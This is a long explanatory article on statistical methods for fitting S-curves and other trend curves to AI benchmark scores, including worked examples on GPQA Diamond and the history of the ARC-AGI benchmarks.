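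- The score itself rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Pimpale and colleagues use the term for this relationship. They also cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. If both held, the score would rise in a straight line over time.

An exponential curve can't describe a benchmark's scores indefinitely, because it keeps growing by the same percentage in each period and scores can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's frontier scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 31% in June 2023 to 87% in July 2025. An exponential through those two points doubles every 17 months, so it would reach 100% in October 2025 and 165% a year later. In Ethan Mollick's GPQA chart, the exponential curve turns flat when it reaches 100%.

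The curve Mollick drew for GDPval, a test that compares AI models' work with that of human experts, had the same problem. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that the curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. A rising straight line would also pass 100%, but later.

The error-rate curve never passes 100%, but it has no slow start. It matches the upper part of a logistic curve well but fits the whole GPQA Diamond series badly. The best model's error rate fell by a third in the first year, from 69% to 46%, and by almost three-quarters in the next 13 months, to 13%.

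The logistic, Gompertz and normal curves all stay within the limits of a percentage score, but using one of them for a quantity with no known upper limit is a much stronger assumption. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as a function of release date with several kinds of curve, including a logistic and an exponential. These two have the same number of parameters, but the logistic's formula produces a plateau even when the data show no sign of one.

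In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons because it had only 12 frontier models and the exponential's two parameters explained at least 96% of the variation. METR expected curves with more parameters to fit the noise. It also noted that the start of a logistic looks almost the same as an exponential, so its data could not show when a plateau would come, if ever.

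### How much noise to expect in each score

Any fitting method relies on an assumption about how far scores stray from the curve. The simplest method, least squares on the raw scores, chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses in percentage points, so a three-point miss counts the same at 50% as at 98%.

Another common method converts the scores to logits and fits a straight line by least squares. It needs only a spreadsheet, but it gives equal weight to equal errors in logits. One percentage point corresponds to 0.04 logits at 50% and about half a logit at 98%, so the line has to pass very close to any score near 100%.

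A binomial likelihood follows the way scores arise. If a model has a chance p of answering each of n questions correctly and gets r right, the fit chooses the curve that maximises the sum, over all models, of

r·ln(p) + (n − r)·ln(1 − p)

The table shows the noise, in percentage points, that each method implicitly assumes on a benchmark with 198 questions. All three methods are set to the same noise level at a score of 50%.

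| Method | Noise at 50% | Noise at 90% | Noise at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on raw scores | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Least squares on logits | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Binomial likelihood | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the record scores at six-month intervals are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%. The logits are −0.41, 0.41, 1.39, 2.20 and 3.89. A least-squares line through them rises by 1.04 logits every six months, which gives a rise time of 16 months.

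The last model got four questions wrong. With a little luck, it might have got only one wrong, for a score of 99.5% and a logit of 5.29. The rise time would then be less than 13 months. With seven wrong, it would be 18 months. Changing the 60% score by three questions in either direction moves the rise time by only about three days. The last point dominates the fit because it lies at the end of the line and because the logit magnifies its noise.

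A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so anyone fitting a line to the logits has to leave it out or replace it with a lower number, and the choice of number affects the slope. A binomial likelihood can use the score as it is. It can also use scores below chance, which have no logit once the floor is set at 25%.

The binomial method assumes that random sampling is the only source of noise. But scores also miss the curve because a developer concentrated on other skills or a tester changed the prompt. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the method would treat every such miss as information about the curve.

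Epoch AI uses a beta distribution for its capabilities index to get around this. The noise shrinks towards 0% and 100% as in the binomial case, following

standard deviation = 2σ·√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the noise at 50%. Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark from the scatter of the results. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first replaces such scores with 0.001 and 0.999. The earlier version of the method, by Ho and colleagues, used least squares on raw scores with a small penalty on large parameter values.

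None of these methods accounts for the upward bias of a running maximum. A lucky score raises the record and also keeps the next few models out of the series. The uncertainty a fitting program reports is therefore usually too small.

### When to fix the floor and the ceiling

The floor is usually known in advance, so estimating it from the data adds an unnecessary parameter. Frontier series also often lack the scores near the floor needed to estimate it.

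The ceiling is harder to estimate, and a fit can do so reliably only if several scores already lie on the plateau. Before that, a curve with a high ceiling and a slow rise can fit the scores as well as one with a low ceiling and a fast rise. Even a well-estimated ceiling describes only the models in the data. *EdgeBench* (2026), which fits S-curves to the scores of AI agents as they interact with a task for longer, warns that its fitted ceiling isn't necessarily an absolute upper limit on performance.

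It is usually better to fix the ceiling with outside information and repeat the fit with other plausible values. An audit of the benchmark's items can supply a first value, but a reliable score above that value rules it out. Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100% for most benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks whose scores can exceed 1, they used 1.67, the average of the highest scores its designers thought achievable.

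Epoch AI did something similar for its index based on WeirdML. It took the chance level and the ceiling of each question from the benchmark's own documentation and rescaled the scores with

adjusted score = (raw score − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level)

It set negative results to zero, so a model that failed because of bad formatting counted the same as one that guessed.

### A worked example with GPQA Diamond

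In a study of models small enough to run on a home computer, Epoch AI published dated GPQA Diamond scores for leading models from June 2023 to August 2025. Thirteen of them set a record. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 97%, the logit of the adjusted score is

y = ln((s − 25) / (97 − s))

where s is now in percent. The ceiling of 97% matches the earlier rough estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, and it is just above the current record of 96.3%.

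| Date | Model | Score | Logit | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | −2.40 | 32.2% |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | −1.82 | 33.1% |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview | 42% | −1.17 | 38.9% |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | −0.82 | 47.1% |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | −0.69 | 53.5% |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | −0.39 | 57.1% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (high) | 62% | 0.06 | 65.1% |
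| 5 December 2024 | o1 | 75% | 0.82 | 72.7% |
| 30 January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 77% | 0.96 | 77.3% |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 1.10 | 79.1% |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 1.51 | 81.1% |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 85% | 1.61 | 85.4% |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | 1.82 | 87.0% |

The least-squares line through the logits is

y = −2.20 + 1.95t

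with t in years since 14 June 2023. It crosses zero at t = 2.20/1.95 = 1.13 years, so the midpoint is 31 July 2024, at a score of 61%. The rise time is 2.77/1.95 = 1.42 years, or 17 months. That is the time from 39.4% to 82.6%, the scores that lie 20% and 80% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

The line explains 98% of the variation in the logits. The typical miss is 2.3 percentage points, about the same as the standard error of 2 to 3 points that Epoch AI gives for its GPQA Diamond scores. However, the misses are not quite random. Three records in a row, from May to September 2024, lie three to five points below the curve. A run like this can mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that something changed, in this case probably the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024.

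#### Other floors and ceilings

The next table shows the fit repeated with a ceiling of 100%, with the 92% ceiling from Krakauer's fit, and with a floor of zero, which assumes that guessing scores nothing.

| Floor and ceiling | Logits per year | Midpoint | Score at midpoint | Rise time | Time from 40% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 97% | 1.95 | 31 July 2024 | 61% | 17.1 months | 18.1 months |
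| 25% and 100% | 1.85 | 23 August 2024 | 62.5% | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 25% and 92% | 2.20 | 19 June 2024 | 58.5% | 15.2 months | 18.5 months |
| 0% and 100% | 1.32 | 27 February 2024 | 50% | 25.2 months | 19.4 months |

Changing the ceiling from 92% to 100% moves the midpoint by two months and the rise time by almost three. For a fixed ceiling, the standard error of the rise time is only about 0.7 months. Most of the difference in rise time comes from how it is defined, because a higher ceiling also raises the score that counts as 80% of the way up. The time between two fixed raw scores (last column) hardly depends on the ceiling. The actual record score took 19 months to rise from GPT-4 Turbo's 42% to the 85% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's June version.

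Ignoring the chance level causes a larger error. The curve with a floor of zero has a rise time of more than two years, but that includes the climb from 20% to 25%, where a model would do worse than guessing.

The 13 scores aren't enough to tell which ceiling is right. The fitted curve typically misses the scores by 2.9 points with a ceiling of 92%, 2.3 with 97% and 2.1 with 100%, and these differences are small compared with the noise in the scores. The three curves nearly coincide within the data but separate soon afterwards. The 100% curve reaches 95% in January 2026, the 97% curve reaches it in May 2026, and the 92% curve never does. Vals AI later measured 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rules out the 92% ceiling.

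#### Other methods and missing models

Least squares on the raw scores, again with a ceiling of 97%, gives a midpoint of 7 August 2024 and a rise time of 16.7 months, almost the same as the fit to the logits. The choice of method makes little difference here because the highest score, 87%, is ten points below the ceiling. It would matter much more if the series included GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, which has a logit of 3.0 with a ceiling of 100% and 4.6 with a ceiling of 97%.

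The series also lacks a score for o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini. An earlier Epoch AI dataset gives it 70%. Replacing o1-mini's 62% with this score changes the rise time by only two days, because the point lies near the middle of the line. The same dataset gives GPT-4 33% instead of 31%. Using the 33% lengthens the rise time by half a month, because the score is close to the floor and at the start of the line.

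The missing model has a larger effect on whether progress appears to have sped up. Separate lines for the six older models and the seven reasoning models have slopes of 1.70 and 2.06 logits a year, which looks like faster progress. Replacing o1-mini with o1-preview lowers the second slope to 1.64 and starts the second line 0.43 logits above the first, which looks instead like a one-time jump equal to about three months of progress.

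### Krakauer's comparison of three curves

To choose between curves, it isn't enough to see which one passes closest to the data. A four-parameter curve can bend to follow the noise, and it will almost always come closer than a straight line. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by charging for each parameter:

AIC = 2K − 2·ln(maximum likelihood)

where K is the number of parameters and the maximum likelihood measures how well the best version of the curve fits. Lower values are better. For least squares with normally distributed noise, the formula becomes, apart from a constant,

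AIC = n·ln(sum of squared misses / n) + 2K

where n is the number of scores. Only differences between curves for the same data have a meaning. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 says very little, and one of more than 10 is strong evidence for the curve with the lower value.

Krakauer used AIC to compare a four-parameter logistic, a four-parameter Gompertz curve and a straight line on the frontier scores of five benchmarks. The table shows how far each curve's AIC lies above the lowest value for the same benchmark:

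| Benchmark | Records | Best curve | Its asymptote | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | logistic | 94% | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 10 | straight line | none | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MATH | 9 | straight line | none | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | logistic | 92% | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 |

Three of the five wins are too small to be meaningful. On MMLU, the AIC is 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz curve and 27.0 for the straight line. On GSM8K, the straight line leads the logistic by 0.8, and on HumanEval the Gompertz curve leads the logistic by 1.1 and the straight line by 2.3. AIC measures only fit and the number of parameters, so an impossible curve can have the lowest AIC, as on HumanEval, where the asymptote is 104%. Limiting the asymptote to 100% would have prevented this.

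The other two results are clearer. On MATH, the straight line beats the logistic by 7.5 units. On GPQA Diamond, both S-curves beat the line by about 13 units, but the logistic beats the Gompertz curve by only 0.1. The GPQA Diamond scores therefore support an S-curve but don't show which kind.

Even on GPQA Diamond, the logistic leads only if AIC is used without a correction for small samples. AIC penalizes complicated curves too little when there are few data points, so statisticians often add 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1), where K is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. If the noise level counts as a parameter, as it usually does, the four-parameter logistic has K = 5 and the straight line K = 3. With eight scores, the correction adds 30 units to the logistic and 6 to the line, which turns the logistic's lead of 13 into a deficit of 11. The straight line would then have the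 better AIC on all five benchmarks.

A straight line is still a poor description, because it eventually passes 100%. The result means that seven to ten scores are too few to estimate four parameters. Krakauer also calls the statistical conclusions provisional because of the small sample. The scores come from both developers' reports and outside tests, so differences in set-up add noise.

Fixing the floor and the ceiling makes the comparison fairer, because the logistic then has two free parameters, the same as the line. When both curves are fitted to the raw scores of the 13 records in the worked example, the best straight line rises by 28 points a year and typically misses by 3.1 points, while the logistic with a ceiling of 97% typically misses by 2.2 points. The logistic's AIC is about 9 units lower than the line's, or about 10 units lower with a ceiling of 100%. The correction for small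 samples doesn't change these differences, since both curves have the same number of parameters. The differences are somewhat too large, because consecutive misses tend to fall on the same side of the curve and 13 records contain less information than 13 independent scores.

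## How often real curves are S-shaped, and which are not

Krakauer's comparison covered only five benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott and colleagues, has the largest count of curve shapes. It sorts 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing into three groups. Some benchmarks have more than one history because researchers report several measures of performance on them.

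| Shape | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The data come from a July 2022 export of Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, so the count covers the period before ChatGPT. None of the three groups was specifically for curves with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, so the count does not show whether there were any complete S-curves.

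### How the clustering worked

Ott and colleagues first turned each history into a daily series by carrying the latest record forward. They rescaled it so that the first record became 0 and the last became 1, and stretched all histories to the same length. They then sorted the histories with a self-organising map, a simple kind of neural network. It starts with a few random curves, then repeatedly picks a history, finds the most similar curve and moves that curve slightly towards the history. After 50,000 repetitions, each history is assigned to the curve it most resembles.

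A complete, symmetric S-curve is much closer to a straight line than to a curve that shoots up at the beginning or the end, so some of the 460 "steady growth" histories may be S-curves.

The rescaling also removes the absolute scores, so a record that rose from 96% to 97% gets the same height as one that rose from 10% to 90%.

Missing results distort the shapes further. When a website lists only some records, several small steps merge into one big one, which can look like a burst. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code contained about a third of all record results. Only 14 of the 365 papers they sampled reported a record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

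The count includes only benchmarks with at least five records over at least a year, which leaves 654 of the 3,765 in the dataset, or about a sixth. This excludes benchmarks whose scores never rose above the floor and those that models mastered within months. Ott and colleagues concluded that gains on a particular task usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern.

### Pieces of a single S

All three shapes could still be pieces of one S-curve that has been truncated, or cut off. A benchmark's record begins at its release and ends when researchers stop using it. The record has no slow start if models already score 20% or more at release, and no plateau if researchers drop the benchmark at 80%.

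The next table shows pieces of a logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100%, rescaled using Ott and colleagues' method. A straight line would reach 25%, 50% and 75% of its height at the three times shown.

| First and last record | Height after a quarter of the time | After half | After three-quarters | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 22% | 50% | 78% | steady growth |
| 50% and 95% | 39% | 70% | 89% | early saturation |
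| 5% and 50% | 11% | 30% | 61% | stagnation, then a burst |
| 2% and 98% | 11% | 50% | 89% | a complete S |

Between 20% and 80%, a logistic curve stays within 1.7 percentage points of a straight line. The sampling error of one run on a 200-question benchmark is larger than that. This may partly explain why straight lines fitted Krakauer's records for MATH and GSM8K so well.

Truncation could therefore explain all three groups. The counts are not enough to confirm this, but the original scores could be used to test it. If truncation is the explanation, histories with early saturation should start in the middle of the scale or higher, and histories with a late burst should start near the floor. Truncation could not explain a record that levels off at 40% on a sound test.

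A well-known chart of benchmark progress starts each curve when the benchmark was published, so it omits any slow start language models had on similar tasks before then. For the 2023 version, Contextual AI, a company that develops AI for businesses, set the best score in each benchmark's original paper to −1 and human performance to 0. Models reached the human level within a year on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and even faster on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Testers could recover the missing early part of the curves by running older models on the newer tests.

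### ARC-AGI-1: four flat years and a leap

Truncation cannot explain a record score that stays flat for years and then leaps within months, as happened on ARC-AGI-1. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

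GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. On Epoch AI's smooth trend line, the expected score of the best available models did not pass 80% until September 2025.

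According to ARC Prize, older language models retrieve patterns from their training data but cannot combine them into a new rule. Larger models of this kind store more patterns, but that does not help with an unfamiliar puzzle. Reasoning models can try many chains of thought until one fits the examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on a later test, reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

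If this is right, the difficulty account failed because it assumes that one capability, growing steadily, drives the score. General capability grew for four years while the skill the puzzles required hardly improved.

But the arrival of reasoning models alone does not explain the leap. In September 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on its semi-private set of 100 puzzles, which outsiders cannot download. It scored 18%, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason before answering. The big jump came three months later, with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

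Extra computation at test time was probably not the main cause either. Using 172 times as much computation raised o3's score by 0.81 logits, or about 0.11 per doubling. The rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% is 4.1 logits, which would take 37 doublings at that rate.

All-or-nothing marking may have made the leap look more abrupt, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. On a grid of 100 cells, a model that got each cell right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 5% of the puzzles. At 99.7% per cell, it would solve 74%. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the rule gets many cells wrong at once, so all-or-nothing marking can explain only part of the leap.

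The progress curve stays near zero for four years only if it is limited to language models. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, before o3.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize reported that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April scored below 3%. In December a Poetiq system that repeatedly refines its answers reached 54%, and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored between 69% and 75%, according to IntuitionLabs. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

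These scores form a fairly ordinary S with a short flat start. They rose from 3% to 90.4% in 15 months, a gain of 5.7 logits, which implies a rise time of about seven months. The o3 score was below 3%, so the rise may have been slightly faster.

Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, went through a similar rise a year later. The winning score was 24% in December 2025, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and 91.25% a year later, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ranking. The entry succeeded through many complementary choices, including separate agents that write and test small programs, a step that revises their answers, and compression of the language model to fit the hardware. Many small improvements are more likely to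 produce a gradual rise than one breakthrough is, but two results a year apart cannot show whether this rise was gradual.

Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 may reflect practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. It cites a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that matched colours to numbers exactly as the ARC data do, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

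ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. This table shows language-model scores on all three tests. The scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's standard set-up.

| Benchmark | Date | Model or system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
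| | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | below 3% |
| | December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69–75% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

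#### A scoring rule that punishes weak players

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not a share of right answers. For each level of a game that the model completes,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

where the human number is roughly the median among people who completed the level. The model can earn a little extra for beating the human number, but a cap keeps a game's total from exceeding 100%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the last one has five times the weight of the first. The tester stops the model when it has used five times as many moves as a person.

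| Levels completed, out of five | Moves compared with a person | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as many | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3 times as many | 2% |
| 3 | twice as many | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 times as many | 30% |
| 5 | the same | 100% |

A model could thus make a lot of progress before its score began to rise, and the score would then rise steeply. For a model that completes every level, halving its moves from 2.2 times the human number to 1.1 times raises the score from 20% to 80%.

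The scoring rule seems to have hidden less progress than one might fear. The foundation had expected models to need many more moves than people even after the models could win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models instead tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The low scores in spring came largely from games that models did not understand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and written reasoning of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often saw correctly what one move did but formed a wrong idea of the game as a whole.

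#### What the models could remember

Test software also kept the scores down. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better if it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with these settings. Its overall score was 38.3%, according to The Decoder. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because every customer can use them and OpenAI had not developed them for the test.

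ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without the model developer's settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with them and 62.7% without. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% and 70.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% and 49.8%. The benchmark is therefore saturated when developers' settings are used, but the best score without them is still 81.2%. The difficulty account assumes that only capability and difficulty determine the score, but on ARC-AGI-3 the software around the model matters just as much.

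Targeted training could also have contributed to the jump in July. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, after the test's format became public. Opus 5 clearly beat Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. This suggests that the jump overstates the gain in general puzzle-solving, though it does not show that Anthropic trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

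### Curves that rise twice

A benchmark may test two abilities that improve at different times. Suppose half of its questions mainly require knowledge, which larger models acquire first, and the other half require long reasoning, which arrives later. The score is then the average of two S-curves:

score = ½ · S₁(t) + ½ · S₂(t)

If the two curves are logistic and equally steep, growth in the total score slows between their midpoints only when those midpoints are at least 0.95 rise times apart. When the second ability arrives soon after the first, the two rises merge into what looks like a single S. With two rise times between the midpoints, the score at the halfway mark still grows at a little under half its top speed. With three, it grows at about an eighth of its top speed and looks like a plateau.

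GPQA Diamond seems to be such a case, since its record shows no visible pause when reasoning models took over in September 2024.

The evidence for two stages is clearer in measures that combine many tests or cover a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on each of four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested the curve's predictions for the next six months, and repeated this as it added data. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall, with both a jump and a steeper slope for the reasoning models, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. Developers also began to use more computation at test time and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the effects of the two cannot be separated using these data.

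The pause is easier to see on ARC-AGI-1, at least if contest programs are included. Their best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% at the start of the 2024 contest, then to 55.5% by its end. Hand-built search programs produced the first stage of progress, and neural networks that keep training on each puzzle's examples produced the second. But search may not have reached its limit in the first stage, since ARC Prize estimates that brute-force search could have scored up to 50%.

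The assumption that one capability determines the score fails here too. Another sign of this is that models can rank differently on different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-mini by 21% to 12.8% on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public puzzles, but o1-mini led by 62% to 54% on GPQA Diamond. No single ranking by capability fits both results. The score could also rise in two steps if there were only one capability but the questions fell into easy and hard clusters, but then models would keep the same order across tests, apart from noise.

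### Tests on which stronger models did worse

The S-curve also requires that a more capable model have a better chance on every question. This was not always true of older language models. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as myths about health. Larger models in the families tested were generally less truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. The trend did not last, and the largest Gopher model scored much higher than the smaller ones.

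A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim, Tay and Le tested still larger models on these tasks. Scores on six tasks fell but rose again with the largest model, while scores on four others kept falling. One explanation for the U-shape is that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task. On this account, small models guess, medium-sized ones solve the misleading task, and large ones recognise the real one.

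A progress curve cannot show a fall in scores, because the frontier score is the highest score so far. If successive models score 50%, 40%, 30% and 85%, the frontier stays at 50% and then jumps to 85%. The curve appears to have a long flat start even though the models were changing.

A similar dip appeared in 2026 when ARC Prize varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned on ARC-AGI-3:

| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
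|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Developer's settings | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

With the standard set-up, a little reasoning halved the score. The standard software keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies, so a model that works things out in hidden reasoning may write down too little. The dip disappears when the software keeps the hidden reasoning, which fits this explanation, though ARC Prize did not test it directly.

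### Scores without an upper limit

A percentage score has to level off by 100%, but some tests report quantities with no such limit. Ratings are the most common example. In the system used for chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the expected share of wins is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

An Elo lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of 76%, 400 points to 91% and 800 points to 99%. If new models gain 200 points a year, their win rate against one fixed old model follows an S-curve while their rating rises in a straight line, because the rating lead is the logit of the win rate, rescaled. Ratings can keep rising as long as new models beat recent ones, but they depend on which models are in the comparison.

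Money earned in a simulated business has no fixed maximum either, though the simulation's customers may have only so much to spend. METR's time horizons and the ECI also have no upper limit. The eight curves Epoch AI chose for these measures ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date, and none of them levels off. That was reasonable for a study of whether progress had sped up, but it means the study could not have found an S-curve.

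The same games can produce both kinds of score. With its developer's settings and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so the capped score can barely rise further. But it used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, and a curve of move counts could keep falling until models found the shortest solution to every level.

The difficulty account's assumption of a fixed stock of questions does not hold for unlimited scores. A normal benchmark is certain to plateau because models run out of questions to solve. A rating or a sum of money levels off only if the models, the opponents or the market stop growing.

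### Benchmarks that stay flat

In spring 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was a prominent example of a benchmark with scores stuck at the floor. The best language-model score rose above the floor about four months after the test's release, compared with less than nine months for ARC-AGI-2 and more than four years for ARC-AGI-1. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the Remote Labor Index and the hardest tier of FrontierMath also started very low and have since risen substantially.

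Less famous benchmarks may still be flat. They are easy to overlook because developers have little reason to publish scores near zero, and counts such as the one by Ott and colleagues exclude benchmarks without several records. The shorter flat starts on newer ARC tests are therefore weak evidence about benchmarks in general. They also partly reflect when each test came out, since ARC-AGI-1 appeared five years before the first reasoning models.

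ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will test whether models can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

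## Predicting the rest of a curve from its start

When a benchmark is partway up its curve, forecasters want to know when the score will level off, and at what height. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue that S-curves describe past data very well but forecast badly unless the data already extend past the inflection point.

The reason lies in the equation behind the logistic curve:

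growth per year = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current score, k the growth rate and L the asymptote. The last factor slows growth, but hardly at all when scores are low. At a score of 2%, it slows growth by 3% if the asymptote is 60% and by 2% if the asymptote is 100%. At a score of 30%, it slows growth by 50% and 30% respectively. Early scores can therefore be used to estimate k, but they give almost no information about L. They can't be used to locate the inflection point either, because a logistic curve reaches it at half of L. Late scores give a good estimate of L but a poor one of k. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis that found this for a similar growth model, using data from after the inflection point.

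In theory, three perfectly accurate scores are enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if the curve really is logistic, which early scores cannot confirm. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is purely exponential until the score reaches half of its upper limit, L. Even an unlimited number of perfect measurements before then would not reveal L. Assuming a logistic shape would give a definite but unjustified answer.

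They also simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the simulations, yet the case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Benchmark curves can also start alike and then diverge, because their first points come from the easiest items, which give little information about how hard the others are.

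### Two curves with the same start

Suppose the best model scores 2% on a benchmark with 500 items. Two logistic curves start at this score and have the same growth rate, 1.5 a year, but one levels off at 60% and the other at 100%.

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptote of 60% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.6% | 45.4% | 56.0% |
| Asymptote of 100% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 16.2% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 89.2% |

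After one year the two curves are less than half a point apart, while the sampling error of a single score is 1.2 points. After 18 months the gap is 1.4 points, still smaller than the sampling error of the difference between two scores. The gap becomes noticeable after about two years, when the lower curve is close to its inflection point. Two years later, the lower curve has almost stopped rising and the upper curve is 33 points above it.

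Forecasting is harder in practice because the growth rate is also uncertain. If the lower curve had a growth rate of 1.57 instead of 1.5, it would stay within a quarter of a point of the higher curve for the first 18 months but still reach only 57% after four years.

### Why the bend seems to be close

Early data are consistent with many possible inflection points, but fitted curves tend to place the inflection point near the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues showed this by fitting logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. The estimated inflection point moved forward with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point.

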